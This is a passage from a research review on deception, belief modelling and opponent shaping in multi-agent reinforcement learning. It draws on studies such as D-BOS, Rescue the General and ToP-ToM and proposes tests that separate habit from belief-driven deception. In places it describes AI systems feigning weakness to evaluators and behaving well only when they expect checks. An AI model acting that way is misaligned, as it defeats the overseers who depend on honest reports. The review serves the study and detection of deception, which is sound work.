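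where π(*a* | *z*) is the probability that a player with role *z* would take that action. Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that the shaper is a spy. The shaper then does something that a loyal player would do 90 per cent of the time and a spy 30 per cent of the time. The estimated probability that it is a spy falls from 0.5 to 0.25. D-BOS calculates how changes to its policy would affect these beliefs over the next few steps, and how the new beliefs would affect its reward. It can learn to reveal its role or hide it, depending on which earns more.

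Sane and colleagues show that D-BOS and LOLA have the same mathematical form. Both follow an ordinary gradient plus a term for how the shaper's parameters change an internal state of the other agent, which is its policy parameters in LOLA and its beliefs in D-BOS. These are still different kinds of attribution, because policy parameters determine what an agent does in any situation, while a belief represents the situation as being a certain way and can be false.

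In the hidden-role game *Avalon*, D-BOS won 55.7 per cent of games when it estimated each observer's perspective separately and looked one step ahead. An agent trained without shaping won 34.3 per cent. When D-BOS used its own perspective for every observer, it won at most 42.3 per cent, and the difference from the unshaped agent was within the experiment's margin of error. The gains in two other games were also uncertain. Sane and colleagues note that observers may not update their beliefs as D-BOS assumes, so a higher score doesn't show that it had their beliefs right. D-BOS also trained alongside its opponents and might do worse against unfamiliar ones.

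### Separating influence on learning from influence on belief

A first way to test whether an agent is shaping an opponent's learning or influencing its beliefs is to freeze the opponent's parameters. LOLA's shaping term disappears when the opponent's step size is zero, but an agent can still influence what a frozen opponent believes. However, freezing parameters doesn't always stop learning. The agents that Weis and colleagues trained could adapt within a game while their parameters stayed fixed.

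Showing the opponent the truth is a better way to tell a false belief from a learned habit. Suppose there is food in the left-hand of two boxes, and the opponent has stopped going there, which benefits the shaper. The opponent might have missed the food being moved there, or it might have learned to avoid that box after repeatedly losing to the shaper at it. If someone opens the lid so that the opponent can see the food, an opponent with only a false belief will go straight to it, while one that has learned to avoid the box will stay away, at least until new experience changes its habit.

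The experimenter can then test whether the shaper knows the difference. Let the food be worth 1 to the shaper if it gets there alone and nothing otherwise, and let it pay 0.2 to keep the lid closed. The two rivals behave identically until the lid opens:

| Why the rival avoids the left box | Shaper's reward if the lid opens | Shaper's reward if it pays to keep the lid closed | Should it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
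| It missed the food being moved there | 0 | 0.8 | Yes |
| It has learned to avoid that box | 1 | 0.8 | No |

A shaper that has only learned that rivals sometimes avoid a box can't tell these cases apart. A shaper that predicts how the rival's habits change, but not what the rival believes, will have no reason to accept the lid's penalty in the first case. To succeed in both, the shaper has to use both what the rival has seen and what it has learned. As with the coloured curtains, the experimenter should keep this choice out of training but show the shaper the lid's penalty and effect before the test.

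## Does intentional deception require a model of the target's beliefs?

An agent that gives up reward to keep a box closed, so that its rival won't see the food inside, is hiding the truth. Deception goes further, because it makes the target believe something false. Whether it requires a model of the target's beliefs depends on the definition of deception, and researchers define it in very different ways.

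### Functional and intentional deception

A stick insect looks like a twig, so predators overlook it. The insect benefits from their mistake but has no control over its shape. This is functional deception, which benefits an agent by misleading another, whether or not the agent represents what the other believes. Biologists often use "deception" in this sense. For example, *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions* defines it as giving a perceiver misleading or distorted information to the deceiver's benefit.

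Deception is intentional only if the deceiver chooses an act because it will cause another agent to believe something the deceiver does not believe.

Many cases fall between the stick insect and a deliberate lie. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. Its owner has a false belief, but the dog may only have learned that whining opens the door. A bluffing poker player, by contrast, wants the opponent to think the hand is strong, and would play differently against someone who had seen the cards. Smith and colleagues suggest testing the dog with a clearly sceptical owner. If it whines just as much, it is probably whining out of habit.

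A program can also mislead unintentionally. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a hypothetical program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and a second to decide whether to admit it. In a quarter of runs, it trades and doesn't admit it. Anyone who judged the program by those runs would call it a liar, although it never selects a report for its effect on the listener.

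### A definition based on behaviour

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Toni and colleagues, 2023) defines deception for structural causal games, which are diagrams of everything that can vary in a game, with arrows showing what influences what. Chance sets some variables, the players' decisions set others, and the rest are the players' rewards. A researcher can fix one variable and work out how the others would change.

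Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition. An agent *S* deceives a target *T* about a claim φ if

1. *S* intentionally causes *T*'s decision,
2. *T* believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. *S* does not believe φ.

Belief and intention both have behavioural definitions here. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. An agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for it were that outcome guaranteed anyway.

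Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, illustrate intention with the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob wouldn't start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

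Sahbane and colleagues apply the definition to a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. The target sees whether the signaller defends or retreats, then decides whether to attack. The signaller earns 2 if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 for doing what suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. The target wants to attack only a weak signaller, so it attacks if the signaller retreats. A weak signaller then earns 2 by defending and 1 by retreating, so it defends.

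The target leaves the weak signaller alone, as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong. If it had seen that the signaller was weak, it would have attacked. By the definition, it falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The signaller also intended to prevent the attack, since if the target were guaranteed not to attack, a weak signaller would retreat and earn 3 rather than defend and earn 2. The signaller doesn't believe that it is strong, so this is deception.

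Because the conditions refer only to behaviour, a program can check them. Sahbane and colleagues wrote one that tried every starting situation in two simple games and rejected any policy that deceived the target. With this check, their agents learned the best honest policy in both games. But each game lasted only one step, and the target never changed its policy. Sahbane and colleagues note that checking every situation might be impractical in larger games.

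### Objections to the behavioural definition

The condition on the deceiver's own belief is easier to meet than it looks. In the war game, signallers defend whether they are weak or strong. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) explains that when an agent would act the same whether a claim is true or false, its behaviour can't reveal whether it believes the claim. The signaller therefore counts as not believing that it is strong, but so would a machine that always defended and had never checked its own strength.

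Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of intention could also apply too widely, attributing intentions to a very broad range of systems that change their behaviour when their environment changes. They prove that it agrees with a definition based on the agent's own beliefs and goals if the agent is robustly optimal, meaning that it would find the best policy after any change to its environment. Trained agents often aren't robustly optimal. In the video game CoinRun, an agent that had trained with the coin always at the far end of the level ran to the end even when experimenters put the coin right in front of it. By the behavioural test, this agent did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course, so by the same test it intended to get them.

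The test can also go wrong if guaranteeing an outcome changes something else. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive, the model refused. Taken literally, the definition implies that the model had translated the instructions to teach the user how to make the explosive. More plausibly, the added sentence clarified the purpose of the instructions or made the model give more weight to avoiding harm.

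Causal games usually assume that the players share correct beliefs about the game and about one another's beliefs. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, give an example where this assumption fails. An evaluator wants to know whether an AI system reports its abilities honestly, and can see those abilities directly. The system wrongly thinks that the evaluator can't see them and will reject a highly capable system. If it is highly capable, it pretends to be weak, and the evaluator rejects it for dishonesty. The attempted deception fails because the evaluator has no false belief. The system's mistaken model of what the evaluator knows explains the attempt, but a diagram of the actual game leaves that model out. Foxabbott and colleagues therefore give each player its own diagram, which includes its view of the other players' diagrams.

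### From causing a belief to representing it

In ordinary language, a deceiver intentionally causes a false *belief*, whereas the formal definition requires that the deceiver intentionally cause a *decision* and that the target have a false belief. An agent could meet the formal conditions by knowing how its actions affect the target's movements, without representing any of the target's beliefs.

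The argument that intentional deception in the ordinary sense requires more than this has four steps:

1. An intentional deceiver chooses an act because it will produce a false belief in the target.
2. An agent can choose an act for the sake of an effect only if something inside the agent stands for that effect and influences the choice.
3. The deceiver doesn't share the false belief, so whatever stands for it must be separate from the deceiver's own view of the world.
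4. The deceiver therefore has a representation of the target's belief, or something that does its work.

An agent's internal state represents a target's belief only if it changes with what the target sees, can differ from the truth, and predicts what the target will do in more than one situation. It does not have to take the form of a sentence or a probability distribution.

Deceivers rarely care about beliefs for their own sake, but people intend the means as well as the end. A con artist who wants money also intends the victim's false belief as a means of getting it. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot that intends to fetch coffee and therefore also intends to get the beans. However, an agent intends a means only if it is a step in the agent's own model of the world. In another of their examples, Louis is on his way to kill his uncle when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian,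 who turns out to be his uncle. Louis didn't intend to kill his uncle that way, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. Similarly, an agent whose model links its own movements directly to the target's, without representing the target's belief, can intend the target's movements but not the belief.

Some designers build a model of the target's beliefs into the deceiving agent. In *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024), the deceiver uses a nested model of its victim to influence the victim's beliefs and, through them, its actions.

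The argument also shows how deception differs from predicting a false belief in a Sally-Anne test. Like a Bayesian observer, a deceiver needs a model of how beliefs arise and lead to actions. But it also has to compare its own possible acts *d* by their effect on what the target believes:

value(*d*) = Σ_b P(*b* | *h*, *d*) × gain(*b*) − cost(*d*)

Here *h* is the history of who saw what, *b* is a possible belief of the target, and gain(*b*) is what the deceiver expects to gain if the target believes *b*. An observer only has to predict the effects of a belief the target already holds, but a deceiver also has to predict how its own acts would change that belief and choose the act with the highest expected gain.

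### Misleading a guard

Suppose there are two boxes, with treasure in the right-hand one. An agent earns 10 if a guard goes to the left-hand box and nothing if the guard goes to the right-hand box. Before going to the treasure, the agent can make a detour towards the left-hand box, which costs 1. A guard who has seen the treasure ignores the agent and goes to the right-hand box. A guard who hasn't seen the treasure but can see the agent goes to the first box the agent approaches. A blindfolded guard, who can see neither, picks a box at random.

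One agent might make the detour out of habit, another whenever the guard can see, and a third only if doing so will give the guard a false belief.

| The guard | Reward with detour | Reward without | Habit | Line-of-sight rule | Model of belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watches and can be misled | 9 | 0 | Detour | Detour | Detour |
| Is blindfolded and guesses | 4 | 5 | Detour | No detour | No detour |
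| Watches but already knows | −1 | 0 | Detour | Detour | No detour |

The first case looks the most like deception, but all three agents take the detour in it. When the guard is blindfolded, only the agent acting from habit still takes the detour. When the guard can see but already knows where the treasure is, the agent following the line-of-sight rule takes the detour, while the agent that models the guard's beliefs does not, because the detour wouldn't mislead the guard.

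If the three cases are equally common, the habit earns an average reward of 4 per trial, the line-of-sight rule earns 4.33, and the model of belief earns 4.67. If only one guard in twenty already knows, switching from the line-of-sight rule to the model of belief raises the average reward by 0.05. An agent trained by reward might never make that switch, even though the agent would mislead guards very effectively.

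Suppose the agent with the line-of-sight rule has learned that guards follow its movements when they can see it, and makes the detour for that reason. If the experimenter blocked the way to the right-hand box, the guard would have to go left anyway, and this agent would skip the detour to save 1. By the behavioural test, it intends the guard's decision. In the first case, the guard also has a false belief that the agent doesn't share, so the agent meets all three conditions of the formal definition. Yet it wastes a detour on the guard who already knows, because it doesn't represent what the guard believes.

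An agent could still pass all three cases with the behaviour rule "make the detour if the guard is watching and didn't see the treasure go into the box". To test for this rule, the experimenter can replace the front of the right-hand box with glass, as long as training never included glass boxes. An agent with only this rule will still make the detour.

Shkolnikov proposes a similar comparison for a language model that reports on its own trading. Denying an illegal trade it made protects the gains, whereas confessing to one it never made earns nothing. A model that favours the falsehood only in the first case is responding to the advantage of misleading someone, not just making errors. In experiments with two families of open-weight models, Shkolnikov found that what the recipient knew could affect the models' preference for a deceptive answer. This evidence is closer to the guard test than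 a count of false statements would be. It doesn't show that the models developed the aim of deceiving on their own, since the prompt or the training data could have supplied it.

### Is a pass necessary or sufficient?

A fourth guard is in the same position as Sally in the Sally-Anne test. This guard saw the treasure go into the left-hand box but missed its later move to the right. The guard will go left whatever the agent does, so the agent earns 10 without the detour and 9 with it. To skip the detour for this reason, the agent has to recognise a false belief that it did not cause, as a child does when predicting where Sally will look.

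Recognising this belief is not sufficient for intentional deception. An agent could correctly predict what the mistaken guard will do without recognising that its own actions could mislead a guard who doesn't know where the treasure is. ToMnet, for example, predicted the behaviour of mistaken agents but could not act. Even an agent that predicts how its actions affect others' beliefs may have no reason to mislead them. If it received a reward of 10 when the guard found the treasure, it could use the same predictions to lead the guard to the right box.

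An animal can deceive functionally without being able to pass a false-belief test, as a stick insect does when predators mistake it for a twig. Intentional deception requires something like the ability the test is meant to measure, which is representing what another agent believes. But a subject with this ability can still fail for other reasons, such as losing track of the object, so failing the test doesn't rule out intentional deception.

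Research on people gives mixed evidence about how closely deception and the ability to model beliefs are connected. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, tested 97 children three times, about four months apart, starting at an average age of just under four. Children's understanding of what others want and of who has access to knowledge predicted how their lying developed, but their understanding of false belief did not. To see that a denial could work, a child may need to know only that a parent hasn't seen the broken vase. Concealing something likewise requires only an understanding of ignorance. If the agent keeps the guard from finding out where the treasure is, the guard has to guess, which is worth 5 to the agent. To earn 9, the agent has to give the guard a particular wrong belief.

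*Deceptive behaviour in autism* reviews a study in which six of 14 autistic adolescents and adults (43 per cent) passed a deception task, but only two of those six could then predict where their opponent would look. The other four may have learned a trick that worked, or found the question harder than the game. In another study in the review, training autistic children and adolescents on first-order theory of mind improved their deception in a game, which suggests that the two abilities are related. The first study's sample is too small to show how often people have one ability without the other.

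Researchers also disagree about whether lying requires theory of mind. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* holds that successful lying requires it, because children who lie better also do better on theory-of-mind stories. That correlation can't show that one ability requires the other, and the same paper places the first spontaneous lies between the ages of two and three, when most children still fail the Sally-Anne test. *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2020) holds that deception requires theory of mind but lying does not. The two positions are compatible if the first is about lies that succeed and the second is about telling any lie at all. A child can say "I didn't do it" without considering what the listener thinks, but will probably need to consider it to keep the story convincing once the listener has seen some of the evidence.

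### When intent doesn't need to be settled

If an agent sends a guard to the wrong box, the guard loses the treasure whether the agent acted from habit or from a model of the guard's beliefs. Some researchers therefore define AI deception by its effects. In *AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) say that a system deceives when it systematically causes false beliefs in others as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth, even if producing false beliefs is not its goal. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, also set intention aside and ask whether a signal leads its receiver to a mistaken belief, whether the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and whether the action benefits or could benefit the sender.

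This approach lets someone who wants to compensate victims or take a harmful system out of use measure how often it misleads people and how much harm this does, without first settling whether a neural network has beliefs and intentions. Requiring proof of intent could also delay action against a system that is already doing damage. Shkolnikov, who argues for separating deceptive outputs from deceptive mechanisms, agrees that the outputs can do harm whether or not the mechanism is deceptive, and points out that even old poker programs cost gamblers money.

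Knowing only the effects of a system's behavior is less useful for predicting what it will do next. Smith and colleagues give the example of chatbots that flatter their users. Developers can measure this flattery and reduce it with further training. But a system that misleads strategically might behave well whenever it expected to be checked, so the measurements would improve while the problem remained. Smith and colleagues argue that overseers need to find such systems in particular, and that current methods can't reliably label examples of them.

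Overseers can learn something about a system's deception without deciding whether it has intentions. They can vary what the person it is dealing with can see and knows, as in the guard test, and observe whether its behaviour changes. A system that misleads its overseers by habit will do so even when they know the truth, so they can catch it by asking questions whose answers they have checked. If it stops misleading them only when it can tell that they know, it will look honest on those questions, and they will have to ask questions whose answers it doesn't realise they have.

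## Have reinforcement-learning agents misled others by modelling their beliefs?

Researchers have trained many agents that mislead others, but it is harder to tell whether any of them do so by modelling what the others believe. An agent that did would, for example, make a detour only when this would fool a guard. The designers may have built a belief model into the agent or given it extra reward for predicting or changing beliefs. Only an agent trained without either could show that reinforcement learning produces such a model on its own. A good experiment would also include a target that can't be misled, because an agent that models beliefs should stop trying to mislead it.

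### Misleading play from reward alone

In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, Lowe and colleagues (2017) used a task called physical deception. In the smallest version, two partners and an adversary move around a plane with two landmarks. One landmark is the target, and only the partners are told which. They get more reward when either of them is close to the target, and less when the adversary is. The adversary is also rewarded for being close to the target, but can identify it only from the partners' movements.

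The researchers trained partners with MADDPG, the basic learner in SymmToM. These partners covered both landmarks about 94 per cent of the time, so their positions didn't reveal the target to the adversary. With DDPG, a method in which each agent learns separately, one partner went straight to the target and the adversary followed.

Covering both landmarks leaves the adversary ignorant of which one is the target, but doesn't give it a false belief. The partners could cover both by following the rule "one of us goes to each landmark", whatever the adversary has seen. Adversaries trained with DDPG reached the target 16.4 per cent of the time against the MADDPG partners. An adversary that picked a landmark at random and got there would succeed half the time, so poor navigation may explain part of the low rate. The agents had no built-in variable for the adversary's belief, and Lowe and colleagues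 do not report looking for a learned one or testing an adversary that already knew the target.

The adversary in this kind of task doesn't need beliefs. *Learning Complex Multi-Agent Policies in Presence of an Adversary* (2020) includes a scripted adversary that moves towards whichever landmark has a partner closest to it. The partners could send it to the wrong landmark just by exploiting this distance rule, with one partner parked at that landmark and the other kept a short distance from the target.

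Some agents trained on ordinary games mislead their opponents as well as hiding information from them. In Stratego, players can't see the ranks of their opponent's pieces. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a game in which the program DeepNash chased an 8 with an unrevealed 2, as if the 2 were a 10. The opponent brought up its Spy, which can capture a 10, and lost it to the 2. In another game, DeepNash moved a real 10 as if it were a weaker piece, and the opponent attacked it with an 8 and lost. According to the 2023 survey *AI Deception*, AlphaStar learned to send forces to places in the video game *StarCraft II* that it was not going to attack, and the poker program Pluribus learned to bluff.

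Bluffing can pay without any model of a particular opponent's beliefs. Suppose there are two chips in a poker pot and a player bets two more. The opponent can pay two chips to see the player's cards, which wins four if the bet was a bluff and loses two if it wasn't. If one bet in three is a bluff, the opponent's average gain from calling is

1/3 × 4 − 2/3 × 2 = 0

so the opponent does equally well by calling or folding. A player can reach this balance by learning how often to bet with weak cards. *Learning to Bluff* (2007), an early experiment with reinforcement learners, similarly concludes that bluffing is "simply playing the odds". In *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025), a reinforcement learner and a game-theoretic algorithm both bluffed in a simplified form of poker. The learner attempted fewer bluffs but succeeded more often.

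The opponents in these examples could all be misled. To test whether the program models its opponent's beliefs, a researcher would have to show the opponent the hidden piece or card and check whether the program still bluffed.

### Rewarding agents for predicting beliefs

Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents extra reward for predicting one another's beliefs. The agents played a version of the physical deception game in which none of them is told the target. The partners can work out the target from a reading that combines their distances to it, but the adversary has to infer it by watching them.

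Each agent's network includes outputs for its own beliefs, such as which landmark is the target. The researchers trained these outputs on the true answers, so an agent's belief is false when the evidence has misled it. Each agent also predicts the belief outputs of the others. Its total reward is

*r* = *r*_task − λ × (1/*K*) Σᵢ error(*B*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ)

where *b*ᵢ is agent *i*'s belief, *B*ᵢ is the prediction of it, *K* is the number of agents, and λ sets the size of the bonus. The agents' real beliefs were available for calculating the bonus during training, but the trained agents had to act without them.

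| Training | Partners' reward | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|
| No belief outputs | 1.89 | −15.32 |
| Outputs for own beliefs only | 2.21 | −15.17 |
| Partners also rewarded for predicting others' beliefs | 2.76 | −17.78 |
| Adversary also rewarded for predicting others' beliefs | 1.64 | −14.01 |

The bonus for predicting other agents' beliefs helped whichever side received it. With it, the adversary found the target more decisively. The bonus is the same whether the predicted belief is true or false, so it encourages an agent to understand the others rather than mislead them.

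These figures are averages over five training runs, and Oguntola and colleagues call them preliminary. They don't report how accurately the agents predicted beliefs. The partners' behaviour had changed little, as they still went to one landmark each, though they sometimes swapped. A bonus for predicting where the others would move next might have helped as much, but the researchers didn't try one. They also didn't test the partners against an adversary that couldn't be misled.

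### Rewarding agents for changing beliefs

Some designers make misleading others part of an agent's objective, which the 2025 survey *AI Deception* calls deceptive reinforcement learning. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) did this in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, using the game Rescue the General. Four blue players have to drag a general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red player tries to find and shoot him, and one green player harvests trees. Red can see the role of every player in view, while the others know only their own.

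Red earns a bonus for actions that make other players less likely to think it is red. For an action *a*, the bonus is −log ρ, where

ρ = π_red(*a*) / Σ_z *P*(*z*) π_z(*a*)

*P*(*z*) is red's estimate of the probability that the other player gives to red having role *z*, and π_z(*a*) is the probability that player would give to a player with role *z* taking action *a*. By Bayes' rule, seeing the action multiplies the probability given to red's true role by ρ.

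A blue player with no other evidence should give a stranger a 0.2 probability of being red, 0.2 of being green and 0.6 of being blue. Suppose a red player does something that the blue player would expect from a red player 10 per cent of the time, a green one 30 per cent and a blue one 40 per cent. The overall probability of that action is 0.32, so ρ = 0.1/0.32 = 0.31, the probability of red falls to 0.06, and the bonus is 1.16. If the blue player were already certain that the other player was red, ρ would be 1 and the bonus zero. The designers therefore built the right response to a fully informed target into the reward, but they don't report testing whether the trained agents followed it.

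The researchers trained four groups of players with the bonus and four without.

| Measure | Red trained without bonus | Red trained with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Probability blue gave to players' true roles | 0.707 ± 0.07 | 0.617 ± 0.08 |
| Red's average score | −8.71 ± 0.04 | −7.21 ± 0.58 |

Aitchison and colleagues calculate that a blue player relying only on the number of players in each role would average 0.659. They conclude that the deceptive red players left blue worse informed than if it had observed nothing. But 0.659 is within the margin of error of both results, and the results differ by only 0.09, less than their combined margin of about 0.11. Red's improvement in score is clearer, though red still lost most games, since it loses 10 points when a general is rescued.

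Red did not learn to hide its role without the bonus, but green learned to hide its own without ever receiving one. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that once red had started to imitate green, green had to avoid looking green to escape blue's attacks. If so, the game's own reward was enough to make green mislead others, but this doesn't show that green modelled what blue believed.

It is also unclear whether red modelled beliefs when it acted. A separate network, the "deception module", learned to predict which role the other players thought red had. The researchers used it to calculate the bonus and discarded it after training. The remaining policy network had learned which actions earned the bonus. That might have required it to track the other players' beliefs, or only to behave like green out of habit.

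In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to hide which of five places it was heading for. An observer saw roughly the first half of the agent's path and guessed the destination. After each episode, the observer learned the true destination, and the agent learned how much probability the observer had assigned to that destination. The agent received a higher reward when this probability was low.

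A fixed deceptive route soon stopped working because the observer learned to recognise it. An agent that adjusted only after each episode also failed to keep up with the observer. The researchers' method, DeMP, used feedback from several episodes to prepare for how the observer would change. Over 400 episodes, it kept the probability the observer assigned to the true destination lower than the other methods did, though its paths were slightly longer.

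DeMP resembles opponent shaping because it anticipates how the observer learns. It receives the observer's prediction after each episode, so it doesn't need to estimate the observer's belief. Its training also pushed that prediction towards equal probabilities for all five places, which would leave the observer uncertain rather than mistaken. Cao and colleagues do not report a test in which the observer already knew the destination.

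### Belief models supplied by the designers

In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), the agents receive no extra reward for deceiving, but their designers gave them complete models of each other. A buyer first walks to an apple or an orange and eats it. A seller sees the choice, infers what the buyer likes, and sets prices for a second round. The buyer's values for the two fruits add to 10, as do the distances to the fruits and their prices.

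Suppose the buyer values the orange at 9.5 and the apple at 0.5. The apple is 1 step away and the orange is 9 steps away. If everyone always picks the better option, a buyer with no model of the seller goes to the orange and gains 0.5. The seller infers from the 9-step walk that the orange is worth at least 9 to the buyer, and charges about 9. The buyer gains another 0.5, for a total of 1.

A buyer that models the seller's inference eats the apple first, losing 0.5. The seller now has little idea which fruit the buyer prefers and charges about 5 for each. The buyer gains 4.5 on the orange, for a total of 4. It gave up 1 point in the first round to gain 4 in the second.

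A more sophisticated seller expects this trick. When one fruit is very close, the seller ignores the buyer's choice and prices both fruits the same. A buyer that models this sceptical seller can add only minor deceptions to those of the first deceptive buyer. Alon and colleagues conclude that theory of mind leads to deception only when the agents' interests conflict.

*(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* reports that overly cautious simulated agents wrongly suspect an honest partner of trickery and lose reward as a result.

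The buyer-seller experiment clearly shows agents misleading others by modelling their beliefs. A buyer without the model concealed nothing, so the model was responsible. But the buyers calculated their choices from models that the researchers had written, so the experiment can't show that an agent would learn such a model from reward. D-BOS, the shaper for hidden-role games, also relied on a supplied rule for how observers update their beliefs. In the buyer-seller experiment, the sceptical seller is close to a target that can't be misled, but every seller could see the buyer's first choice. Alon and colleagues suggest studying how much a buyer would pay, or want to be paid, to reveal its choice, and how much a seller would pay to see it.

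### Reverse psychology in a card game

In ToP-ToM, the model that Yu and colleagues built for a simulated card game, a robot advises a human partner. The game is Cheat, in which players discard cards face down and may lie about what they are. The robot knows whether the opponent has lied and advises its partner whether to call out the lie. The partner is also simulated, and how it takes the advice depends on its trust in the robot, *T*, which runs from 0 to 1. The formulas for the partner's behaviour simplify to

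P(call | robot advises calling) = σ(*T* − *p*)

P(call | robot advises not calling) = σ(1 − *T* − *p*)

Here *p* is a number between 0 and 1 calculated from the cards, and σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. When trust is below 0.5, the partner is more likely to call if the robot advises against it. If *T* = 0.3 and *p* = 0.2, for example, the partner calls 52 per cent of the time when advised to call and 62 per cent of the time when advised not to.

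Yu and colleagues recorded 8,000 games with a robot that gave random advice, then trained policies on the recordings. One policy, rewarded only for the team's performance, learned to give a distrustful partner the opposite of the right advice, which Yu and colleagues call reverse psychology. Another policy was also always rewarded for the partner's trust, while the ToP-ToM policy received the trust reward only when trust was low.

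| Policy | Team accuracy, low trust | Team accuracy, overall | Reverse psychology, opponent lied | Reverse psychology, opponent was honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random advice | 0.53 | 0.61 | – | – |
| Team performance only | 0.73 | 0.74 | 3,484 | 454 |
| Trust always rewarded | 0.54 | 0.68 | 1,338 | 1,547 |
| ToP-ToM | 0.42 | 0.63 | 192 | 1,468 |

The difference between the last two columns matters because the cards are turned over only after a call. If the opponent lied, the robot says "don't call". The distrustful partner then calls and sees that the advice was wrong. With the paper's settings, this could lower trust from 0.40 to 0.34. If the opponent was honest, the robot says "call", the partner doesn't, and the cards stay face down, so trust is unchanged.

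Yu and colleagues conclude that the policy trained only for team performance could make trust collapse. That follows from their model of the partner, but they report no trust scores. ToP-ToM avoided nearly all the reverse psychology that the cards would expose, but its overall accuracy was barely better than with random advice, and its accuracy at low trust was worse.

The robot received an estimate of its partner's trust, calculated from how often the robot's advice had been right or wrong. It only had to learn how to use this estimate. The best response was easy to find because the researchers had programmed the partner to lean towards the opposite of advice it distrusted. Reverse psychology is also an odd case of deception, because the robot says something false about the cards to make the partner act as if the partner knew the truth.

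Yu and colleagues mention another model of people, in which a distrustful partner ignores the robot. This model would have made a good control, because reverse psychology can't work on such a partner.

### A missing test

| Study | Where the belief information came from | Evidence that the agent learned its own belief model | Control with a target that could not be misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowe and colleagues | None supplied | None | None reported |
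| Oguntola and colleagues | Belief outputs, with a reward for predicting others' beliefs | Higher reward, but no accuracy figures | None reported |
| Aitchison and colleagues | A separate module used to reward changing others' beliefs | None for the policy itself | None reported |
| Cao and colleagues | The observer's predictions, used as a reward | None | None reported |
| Alon and colleagues | A complete model of the other player | None, since it was supplied | Only a sceptical seller |
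| Yu and colleagues | An estimate of the partner's trust | None, since it was supplied | None reported |

None of these studies gives the same agent both a false-belief test and a deception test. A false-belief test would show whether the agent can track another agent's false belief when it didn't cause that belief, and a deception test would show whether it uses this ability to mislead others.

Two of the experiments already had much of what a combined test would need. Oguntola and colleagues could have scored the partners' predictions separately for moments when the adversary thought the wrong landmark was the target, then checked whether the partners behaved differently towards an adversary that already knew the target. In Rescue the General, the researchers could have given the deception module a false-belief test, because it predicted what each player thought red's role was, and they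 could compare those predictions with the players' real opinions. But the module didn't choose red's actions, so to link a pass to red's deception, they would also have had to find the same information in the policy network and show that changing it changed whom red tried to fool.
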